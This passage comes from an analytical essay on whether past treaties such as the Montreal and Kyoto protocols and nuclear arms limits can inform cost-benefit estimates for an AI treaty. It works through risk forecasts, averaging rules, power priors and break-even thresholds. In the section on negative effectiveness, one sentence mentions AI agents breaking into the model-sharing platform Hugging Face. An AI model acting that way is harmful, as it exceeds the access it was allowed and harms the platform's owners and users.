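| Ratio if the treaty costs $9,000 | 22 | 1.1 | 0.13 |
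| Ratio if it costs $51,000 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Effectiveness needed to break even at $9,000 | 0.5% | 9% | 75% |
| Effectiveness needed to break even at $51,000 | 2.6% | 51% | Impossible |

The last two rows show that evidence about e from past treaties is most likely to change the minds of people who put the risk somewhere between 0.12% and 20%. People who put it at 20% should want either treaty even if it works very badly. People who put it at 0.12% should reject the expensive treaty however well it works, and should want the cheap one only if it removes at least three quarters of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should want the cheap treaty if it removes 50% of the risk, but not if it removes 5%.

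The example is deliberately crude. It treats the whole risk as falling on people now alive, but the forecasts run to 2100, and many of these people will die of other causes before then. If only half of the risk falls within their lifetimes, both ratios halve. The correction should probably be larger for the sceptics, who spread their risk more evenly over the next thousand years. The example also assumes that every catastrophe kills everyone, although some people might survive a collapse of civilisation. On the other hand, it gives no value to future generations. When Jones adds a future population the size of today's, the stakes triple.

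The two groups also aren't typical. Rosenberg and colleagues chose them because they disagreed strongly, and staff at the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, helped find the worried participants. The forecasts date from April and May 2023, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In a larger survey published in 2024, which Jones cites, the median answer from more than 2,500 AI researchers was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. With those answers, the cheap treaty's ratio would be about 6 or 11. Newer forecasts might narrow the range, but a ratio based on any one of them would still mostly reflect that forecast.

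Debate didn't narrow the range much either. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said their views had changed for reasons other than the arguments made during the project. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, but they disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Answering one of the best questions they found that will be settled by 2030 should close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

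The two groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. An analyst who valued a treaty by those outcomes would find much less disagreement about L. But hardly anyone expects a treaty signed this decade to have a predictable effect over a thousand years, so any estimate of e would be close to guesswork.

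Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, even if its probability is unsettled. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty is no excuse for postponing measures against irreversible harm. This principle could justify doing something, but it is less help in choosing between the $9,000 treaty and the $51,000 one, because that choice depends on how large the risk is.

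### Kyoto as a test

An analyst who still wants to apply the ozone ratio to AI can first try it on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 borrowed a good deal from Montreal. It set binding greenhouse gas targets for rich countries and easier terms for poorer ones, and donors later pledged $410 million a year to help poorer members with technology. Sunstein lists seven similarities between the two problems, including that the gases last a long time, come from many countries and pose a problem that no country can solve alone. Kyoto was therefore as likely as any treaty to belong in the same reference class as Montreal.

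Sunstein takes estimates for Kyoto from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The table shows them beside the American valuation of the ozone treaty.

| | Montreal, United States | Kyoto, United States | Kyoto, world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $3,575 billion | $12 billion | $96 billion |
| Costs | $21 billion | $325 billion | $217 to $338 billion |
| Ratio | 170 | 0.04 | 0.3 to 0.4 |

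The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars, which makes no difference to the ratios. The lower world cost accounts for the money Eastern European countries would have made from selling emission permits.

Transferring the ratio of 170 to Kyoto would have been wrong by a factor of about 4,600. Economists test transfers by their percentage error, which here would be about 460,000%, compared with the usual median of 39%. Multiplying Kyoto's American costs by 170 would also have implied benefits of $55 trillion, although Nordhaus and Boyer put the entire worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion. The Canadian study of ozone had a global ratio of about 2 because it put no price on deaths. Transferring that ratio to Kyoto would have been much more accurate, though still too high by a factor of four to seven.

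The Kyoto estimates are open to dispute. Sunstein uses them to show how the treaty looked to American officials at the time, without endorsing them. A lower discount rate or a chance of abrupt warming would raise the benefits a lot. American costs could have ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade permits. Even if the benefits were ten times as high, the American ratio would be only 0.4, and the world ratio would be about 3 or 4.

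Kyoto's ratio was low, even though the harm from climate change (L) was large, because the treaty's effectiveness (e) was tiny. Its worldwide benefits of $96 billion were 2.4% of the $4 trillion in damage, so e was about 0.02, compared with 0.98 for the American valuation of Montreal. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. It put no limits on emissions from China, India and other developing countries, couldn't undo past emissions, and required rich countries only to cut emissions to slightly below 1990 levels.

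Addressing climate change had higher costs than protecting the ozone layer because so much of the economy depends on fossil fuels. Magraw (2008), in a reply to Sunstein, stresses that far more activities cause climate change than caused ozone loss, and that addressing it requires a much wider range of measures. Jehn points out that fossil fuel companies also had more to lose than CFC producers, because they would have little business left without fossil fuels.

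People could see most of these differences in 1997, so a careful analyst would have adjusted for them. Restricting AI resembles cutting greenhouse gas emissions in its costs, since AI is spreading through the whole economy and leading AI companies have no comparable product to switch to. AI resembles ozone depletion in whom it could harm. Sunstein reports that skin cancer threatened Americans directly, while the worst damage from warming seemed unlikely to fall on the United States. An AI catastrophe would also threaten Americans directly, which gives their government more reason to join a treaty if it believes in the risk. The first similarity lowers the benefit-cost ratio and the second raises it, and nobody can tell from Montreal and Kyoto alone which matters more.

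### What might still carry over

An analyst may do better to transfer a narrower estimate, such as the effect of a penalty or an inspection on whether states comply. Those effects depend on what a government expects to lose if it stays out or cheats, so estimating them doesn't require putting a dollar value on an AI catastrophe.

Trade restrictions are a good candidate. Jehn, drawing on the economist Scott Barrett, explains that strict penalties for members can backfire because countries may then prefer not to join. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions avoided this because they penalised countries for staying out. Jehn doubts that such restrictions would work for climate change, because almost everything traded involves fossil carbon, so there is no narrow class of goods to restrict.

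AI falls between the two. Advanced chips are a narrow class of goods made in a few factories, so members could refuse to sell them to outsiders. This would put pressure on countries to join and limit what they could build if they didn't. It would have less effect on a country that made its own chips. Montreal's restrictions on products made with the banned chemicals would work poorly for AI, because goods made without AI may soon be as hard to find as goods made without fossil carbon.

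Jehn also relays Barrett's warning about uncertain thresholds. If countries know exactly how much pollution will cause a disaster, they can share out a safe total, and each has a reason to stay within its share as long as the others do. If the threshold is uncertain, each is tempted to assume it is at the high end of the possible range. Nobody knows how much training compute makes a model dangerous, so this part of the climate record may be more relevant to AI than Montreal's success.

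An equation for verification can be transferred to AI more safely than a detection rate. Even if inspectors caught a known share of secret weapons programmes, that share wouldn't apply to hidden training runs. But Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring cheating could apply to both, with new numbers. Under that condition, a 67% chance of detection was enough in the invented arms agreement used earlier, where the gain from cheating was 80. Superintelligent AI might be worth much more than that to a cheater. If the gain is 160, even certain detection can't deter cheating, because the expected gain from cheating is 15 and the agreement is worth only 10 to the cheater. If a cheater would also lose access to foreign chips, and this doubled its loss to 20, a 72% chance of detection would be enough.

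## Combining the historical record with judgement about AI

After working out which evidence from past treaties applies to AI, an analyst still has to combine it with a judgement about AI. Guest found this easy, because the estimate from past treaties was about 4.5 years of negotiation and judgement lowered it only to four. It is much harder when the two disagree. In what seems to be the fullest worked example, the chance of success based on the historical record was about eight million times the chance based on the author's judgement. Whether the project looked excellent or worthless then depended on the rule for averaging the two estimates.

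### An estimate for nuclear arms limits

The example comes from nuclear arms control. *Shallow Report on Nuclear War (Arsenal Limitation)* (Tan, 2023), written for the research group CEARCH, estimates what donors would achieve by funding a campaign to lobby the United States, Russia and China to keep no more than 350 warheads each, roughly what China had at the time. Tan spent only a week on the report, had low confidence in it, and now calls it out of date. It is still worth studying because it gives a number for every factor in the formula and explains where each came from.

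To estimate a, the chance of agreement, Tan began with three reference classes. For the nuclear class, Tan divided the number of years in which Washington and Moscow signed a treaty by the number in which they were negotiating one. The other two classes contain one treaty each. Talks on chemical weapons began in 1981 and the two countries signed in 1993, while talks on biological weapons ran from 1969 to 1972. Tan gave the nuclear record the most weight and arrived at 17%.

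This 17% is a yearly rate, but Tan used it as the chance that the whole campaign succeeds. Tan's budget assumes about ten years of lobbying, and a constant 17% a year would give an 84% chance of success over that time. However, Tan already had good reasons to distrust the outside view. Governments tend to open talks when the politics favour a treaty, so years of negotiation are not typical. Governments also started all of these talks themselves, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade them to negotiate.

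For the inside view, Tan assumed that any policy campaign has at most a 10% chance of success, and lowered this to 1% because great powers find nuclear weapons so useful. Tan then adjusted this to 0.7% for the United States, because its allies in eastern Europe might see talks with Moscow as weakness. The estimate was 0.3% for China, because it dislikes the openness that arms control requires, and 0.1% for Russia, because its losses in Ukraine may make it rely more on nuclear weapons. Multiplying the three estimates gives 0.0000021%, or about one in 48 million.

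Tan trusted the inside view more and gave it about ten times the weight of the outside view. The weighted average is (1 × 17% + 10 × 0.0000021%) / 11, or 1.5%.

| Factor | Tan's estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| a, chance of agreement | 1.5% | Past treaties and judgement |
| h, share of the period it holds | 2% chance of reversal each year | Past treaties |
| e, effectiveness | 48% | Assumption that harm is proportional to warheads |
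| L, harm without a treaty | 38.8 billion healthy years of life | Casualty studies, surveys and judgement |
| C, cost | $17.6 million | Budgets of a real campaign and an imagined one |

Tan concluded that spending $100,000 on lobbying would save about 3.3 million healthy years of life. That is around 5,000 times what the same money would achieve at a top charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar.

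This result depends heavily on the historical record. CEARCH had earlier estimated that lobbying to abolish nuclear weapons would save only 248 healthy years per $100,000, about 13,000 times less. Tan attributes the difference to limits being far easier to achieve than abolition, since Moscow has signed many treaties limiting nuclear weapons, while countries have given them up entirely only in unusual circumstances, such as the end of apartheid in South Africa.

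The published figures are slightly inconsistent. A 1.5% chance of removing 48% of the harm removes about 0.7% of it in expectation, or 0.004% per $100,000 at a cost of $17.6 million. Tan gives 0.009%, roughly the result of leaving out the 48%. Correcting this would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness from 5,000 to about 2,400 times that of a GiveWell charity.

To get the 2% reversal rate, Tan divided the years in which the United States or Russia abandoned a nuclear treaty by the years in which they could have done so but didn't. The lifespans given earlier for the four treaties between Washington and Moscow imply roughly similar rates. Those treaties lasted a combined 91 years, which gives 2.2% a year if only the two withdrawals count and 4.4% if all four endings do. Over twenty years, a treaty would be in force for an average of 82% of the period at Tan's rate and 66% at the 4.4% rate.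 An analyst could reasonably use either rate for an AI treaty between similar rivals, but neither accounts for the possibility that better algorithms make a cap useless while it is still in force.

The 48% estimate has much weaker support. It assumes that harm is proportional to the number of warheads fired. In Tan's scenarios each side fires 1,000 or 1,100, so a limit of 350 would remove about two thirds of the harm. The overall figure falls to 48% because the treaty wouldn't affect a war between India and Pakistan. But Tan's casualty figures fit the assumption poorly. Tan estimates 5.45 billion famine deaths after a war between Russia and NATO, and 1.48 billion after one between India and Pakistan, which together have only a few hundred warheads. This suggests that cutting a very large arsenal prevents less harm than the assumption implies.

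Tan also kept the chance of nuclear war at 0.6% a year regardless of the number of warheads, so e could not be negative. The report includes extra deaths from the conventional wars that nuclear weapons may deter, but the harm from those wars is less than 0.001% of the benefits. An equivalent assumption for AI would be that halving training compute halves the harm, and there is no good reason to expect that.

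### How to average two estimates

Within a week, a commenter named Denkenberger objected to the way Tan had averaged the two chances of success. Denkenberger argued that the geometric mean is more appropriate when estimates differ this much in size. It multiplies the numbers and takes a root, instead of adding them and dividing. The ordinary average of 1 and 100 is 50.5, and their geometric mean is 10. With the same weights of 1 and 10, Tan's estimates give

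0.17^(1/11) × 0.000000021^(10/11) ≈ 0.00000009, or about 0.00001%.

Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, later calculated that this would make the campaign about 3% as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The table also shows the results for equal weights.

| Type of average | Weights, outside to inside | Chance of success | Cost-effectiveness compared with GiveWell's top charities |
|---|---|---|---|
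| Ordinary | 1 to 1 | 8.5% | 30,000 times |
| Ordinary | 1 to 10 | 1.5% | 5,000 times |
| Geometric | 1 to 1 | 0.006% | 21 times |
| Geometric | 1 to 10 | 0.00001% | 0.03 times |

Tan called the result robust because the campaign would still beat a GiveWell charity if its chance of success were a thousand times lower. Switching to the geometric mean makes that chance about 170,000 times lower.

The inside view gets ten elevenths of the weight in the ordinary average but has almost no influence on the result. If Tan had put the inside view at 0.01%, nearly 5,000 times higher, the average would have risen by less than 0.01 percentage points.

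*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average against the geometric mean of the odds, which gives nearly the same answer as the geometric mean of the probabilities when the probabilities are small. Suppose one of two models is roughly right, but nobody knows which. The chance of success is then the ordinary average of the two models' answers, weighted by how likely each model is to be right. If Tan's weights mean that the 17% estimate has a one in eleven chance of being right, the answer can't be below 1.5%, however small the other estimate is. With the geometric mean, a single carelessly low estimate can also pull the result arbitrarily close to zero.

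Commenters on that post gave reasons against using the ordinary average. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the ordinary average is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket seem worth buying. Another commenter simulated forecasters who follow the same evidence as it builds up but stop at different times. Averaging the logarithms of their odds worked better, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from those who had seen more evidence.

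Neither average is right when the estimates rest on separate evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who both start at 50%, collect independent evidence, and each end at 25%. Someone who knows all this should estimate 10%, lower than either expert's estimate.

Tan's problem looks more like this last kind, because the outside view is a starting point and the facts about today's politics are further evidence. An analyst could start with odds of about 1 to 5, which is 17%, and ask how much more often such unfavourable politics come before a failed campaign than before a successful one. If they come before failures ten times as often, the chance falls to 2%. Reaching 1.5% would take a factor of about 13, and reaching 0.00001% would take a factor of about two million. The war in Ukraine and China's dislike of inspections are bad signs, but they can't justify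 a factor of two million. By this test, Tan's 1.5% is much easier to defend than the geometric mean, though the 17% it starts from may be too high.

The inside view itself was also implausibly low. Denkenberger pointed out that success becomes more likely if the three countries' decisions are correlated, and they surely would be, since each would cut its arsenal largely because the others were doing so. Tan defined each country's chance as conditional on the other two agreeing, but multiplied the three as if the decisions were independent. If the United States had a 0.7% chance of agreeing, China a 10% chance if the United States agreed, and Russia a 30% chance if both did, the joint chance would be 0.021%, which is 10,000 times Tan's figure. With Tan's weights, the ordinary average would then be 1.6% and the geometric mean 0.04%, a difference of a factor of 40 instead of 170,000. Even at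 0.04%, the campaign would be over 100 times as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity.

The same mistake would be easy to make with an AI treaty. If the United States and China each have a 10% chance of accepting a cap, multiplying gives a 1% chance that both accept. But if China has an 80% chance of accepting once the United States has, the chance that both accept is 8%.

Tan took the criticism well. By 2024 Tan preferred the geometric mean when estimates differ only because of the method behind them, and the ordinary average when they reflect a real difference, such as a policy that affects some people more than others. In May 2025 Tan said that CEARCH had dropped the project about two years earlier. Tan couldn't recall exactly why, but mentioned having doubted that lobbying would work and suspected that the estimates would fall, given "how sensitive they are to even small methodological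 changes".

### Counting a past case as a fraction of a case

A method suits weak evidence better if a small change in it doesn't change the answer 170,000-fold. One option is to count each past treaty as a fraction of a case, which statisticians call a power prior. If w is the fraction, s the number of successes and n the number of cases, a uniform prior gives a mean success rate of

(w × s + 1) / (w × n + 2).

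When w is 1, this is the earlier formula for small samples. When w is 0, the past treaties have no influence and the estimate stays at 50%. If three of five treaties succeeded and w is 0.2, the five treaties count as a single case with 0.6 of a success, and the mean is 1.6 / 3, or 53%. The table also shows results for the sceptic from the earlier calculation, whose prior has a mean of 20%.

| Weight of each treaty | Mean, uniform prior | 95% interval, uniform prior | Mean, sceptic's prior |
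|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3 to 98% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 53% | 8 to 95% | 27% |
| 1 | 57% | 22 to 88% | 40% |

Discounting the treaties hardly changes the mean under a uniform prior, but it widens the interval a lot. It also leaves the two people further apart, by 27 percentage points if each treaty counts as a fifth, compared with 17 if each counts in full. That seems right, because weak evidence shouldn't bring people with different starting points close together.

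An analyst can calculate w from judgements about how independent the treaties are and how relevant they are to AI. Five treaties with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.7 independent cases, which would lower w to a third. If each treaty also provides only 60% as much evidence about AI as an actual AI treaty would, w falls to 0.2.

The weights needn't be equal. For example, an analyst might want to estimate whether members would largely keep to a cap on training compute. The Montreal Protocol, START and New START count as successes, and the Washington Naval Treaty and the intermediate-range treaty as failures. The analyst might give the naval treaty a weight of 0.4, because it placed demanding limits on something that rival powers badly wanted. The nuclear treaties might get 0.2 each, and Montreal 0.1, because CFCs had good substitutes. Together, the five treaties count as 1.1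 cases and 0.5 successes, and the mean is 1.5 / 3.1, or 48%.

Combining the historical record of three successes in five with judgement about AI gives a probability of success slightly below 50%. There is so little evidence that the interval would still cover most of the range from 0 to 100%. The estimate also covers only compliance, not how much harm a cap would prevent.

An analyst who uses a past treaty has to decide how much it counts. Nobody can measure the weight w, which is the obvious objection to this method, but a reader can argue with a weight of 0.2 more easily than with a remark that ozone is "instructive".

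### Effectiveness that may be zero or negative

A treaty can have negative effectiveness, meaning it makes things worse, but a success rate can't fall below zero. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a debate on pausing AI in which everyone thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether a pause would make things better or worse. Views have continued to shift in 2026. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, written after AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes a conversation with a contributor at Anima Labs that left its author, who had advocated a pause, more wary of one.

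*AI pause will likely backfire* gives one reason e could be negative. It says a global pause is unlikely, but argues against one even if it were possible, because the institutions needed to enforce it would raise the risk of a permanent global tyranny.

Whether such a side effect makes e negative depends on how dangerous AI is without a treaty. Suppose a treaty halves the risk of an AI catastrophe but adds a 2% chance of a tyranny that is just as bad. If the original risk is 10%, the total falls to 7% and e is 0.3. If it is 2%, the total rises to 3% and e is −0.5. People who agree on everything the treaty does can therefore disagree about the sign of e because they disagree about L.

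An analyst can allow for this by listing several possible values of e and the chance of each. The figures below are invented.

| How the treaty turns out | Chance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| It backfires | 20% | −0.3 |
| It changes nothing | 30% | 0 |
| It helps somewhat | 30% | 0.3 |
| It works well | 20% | 0.7 |

The average effectiveness is 0.17. An analyst who considered only the treaties that help would get 0.46, nearly three times as much. The treaty in the first worked example had a 20% chance of adoption and 1,000 units of harm at stake. Its expected net value is 7 units with an effectiveness of 0.17 and 36 units with 0.46.

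A single average can also mislead when the possibilities are far apart. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* distinguishes past moratoriums on technology that were soon lifted, such as the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, from those that became indefinite legal bans. It argues that an indefinite pause on AI would be substantially worse than a brief one and probably harmful overall. If half of all moratoriums last two years and the rest last at least twenty, the average h over twenty years is 0.55, although each moratorium holds for either 10% or 100% of the period. Someone who thinks a short pause helps and a long one does harm needs to keep the two cases separate.

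### How effective a treaty has to be

Another way to use weak evidence is break-even analysis, which means working out how good a treaty would have to be to repay its cost and then judging whether it is likely to be that good. Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) illustrates this with a project that has $60 million in benefits and $55 million in costs but would kill a thousand sea otters. The project is worthwhile unless each otter is worth at least $5,000, so an analyst only has to judge whether an otter is worth more or less than that.

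Government agencies face the same difficulty with benefits that they can't price. Sunstein (2024) describes how the US Department of Transportation justified a rule on rear visibility in cars. The department pointed out that very young children were at risk, sometimes from their own parents' driving, so the standard value of about $9 million for an avoided death might be too low. Break-even analysis would show how much higher the value has to be to justify the rule.

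It also helps with Tan's lobbying campaign. If a 1.5% chance of success makes the campaign 5,000 times as good as a GiveWell charity, the campaign would match the charity with a chance of about one in 350,000, or one in 160,000 with the missing 48% put back. Instead of choosing between two averages, we can then ask the simpler question of whether a ten-year campaign has a better chance than that. Most people would probably say yes, if they accept the rest of Tan's figures.

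For an AI treaty that states have agreed to, the break-even effectiveness is C / L, the treaty's cost divided by the expected loss without it. At a 1% risk and Jones's $10 million for an avoided death, the earlier treaty costing $9,000 a person would break even at 9%. The chance of collapse raises this threshold only slightly, because the costs would also stop when the treaty ended. Even if all the danger came in the tenth year and the treaty had a 4.4% chance of collapsing each year, the threshold would rise from 9% to less than 12%.

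Jones suggests that spending 5% of GDP a year could be worthwhile to reduce a 1% risk over two decades, depending on how effective the spending is. In the United States, 5% of GDP a year comes to about $85,000 a person over twenty years, so the spending would have to remove at least 85% of the risk to break even. Spending 1% of GDP a year would have to remove at least 17%.

The invented range for e has an average of 17%. At a 1% risk, that is above the 9% needed for the $9,000 treaty and well below the 51% needed for the $51,000 treaty. Any average between 9% and 51% would lead to the same advice, so people who disagree about whether past treaties support an e of 15% or 40% don't need to settle that question to decide on these two treaties.

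Sunstein suggests using upper and lower bounds to discipline this kind of analysis. A treaty is worth adopting if even the lowest plausible value of e exceeds the threshold, and not worth adopting if even the highest falls short. Someone who puts the risk from AI at 0.12% could reject the $9,000 treaty this way, since it would need an effectiveness of 0.75 and the highest value in the range is 0.7. But bounds can't justify approving an AI treaty while the lowest plausible value of e is negative, because the threshold is always above zero. A supporter has to argue from the average value of e, which requires estimating how likely the treaty is to backfire.

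The possibility of a negative e also changes the value of campaigning. Cheap lobbying with a huge potential benefit is a good bet only if the treaty is probably worth having. Suppose a $100 million campaign promotes the $9,000 treaty, the risk is 1% and e is 0.2. The treaty would be worth a net $11,000 to each of about 340 million Americans, so the campaign would pay off if it raised the chance of agreement by one in 37,000. If e is only 0.05, the treaty would cost each person a net $4,000, and the more the campaign raised the chance of agreement, the more harm it would do.

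### Whether to use a historical number at all

An analyst could reasonably leave past treaties out of the calculation. No past treaty closely resembles a cap on training compute, so the right weight may be near zero. Tan's estimate shows how much a result can depend on minor choices. A published number can also lose its caveats, as Guest's did when Yadav reused it. Finke's notice period shows that an analyst can sometimes manage well without a historical starting point.

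The usual reply is that people who give no number still have an unstated prior. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, a website that supports an AI ban, defends using force against a country that refuses to comply. "This method has worked before", it says, noting that the world has managed nuclear proliferation fairly well and avoided a large nuclear war for over eighty years. It gives no figure, but the argument persuades only if the reader takes the nuclear record as evidence that e is well above zero.

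Opponents of a moratorium also rely on a base rate without giving a number. *AI pause will likely backfire* places the burden of proof on supporters because governments don't enforce pauses on most new technologies. Its reference class is new technologies in general rather than nuclear weapons. The two sides should be arguing about which class is relevant, but this disagreement is easy to miss when neither states a prior.

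Writing the prior down can also show how little support history gives to the claim that treaties "worked before". By the earlier calculation, someone who starts with a 50% probability that nuclear treaties halved the risk of war would raise that probability to only about 60%, even after eighty years of peace.

Break-even analysis can reveal someone's unstated prior. A person who puts the risk from AI at 10% and thinks the $51,000 treaty is worth its cost must believe it would remove at least 5% of the risk. A person who accepts the same risk and the same way of valuing it but thinks even the $9,000 treaty isn't worth its cost must believe that treaty would remove less than 1% of the risk, and probably expects it to backfire.

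A historical prior may still be inaccurate, and an analyst who thinks past treaties are irrelevant can set its weight, w, to zero. The result still depends on a prior, because the formula then returns 50% for one person and 20% for another. It seems best to state the weight and give the result both with and without the past treaties. If the recommendation is the same either way, nobody needs to settle how much AI resembles ozone or missiles. If it changes, readers can judge the resemblance for themselves.
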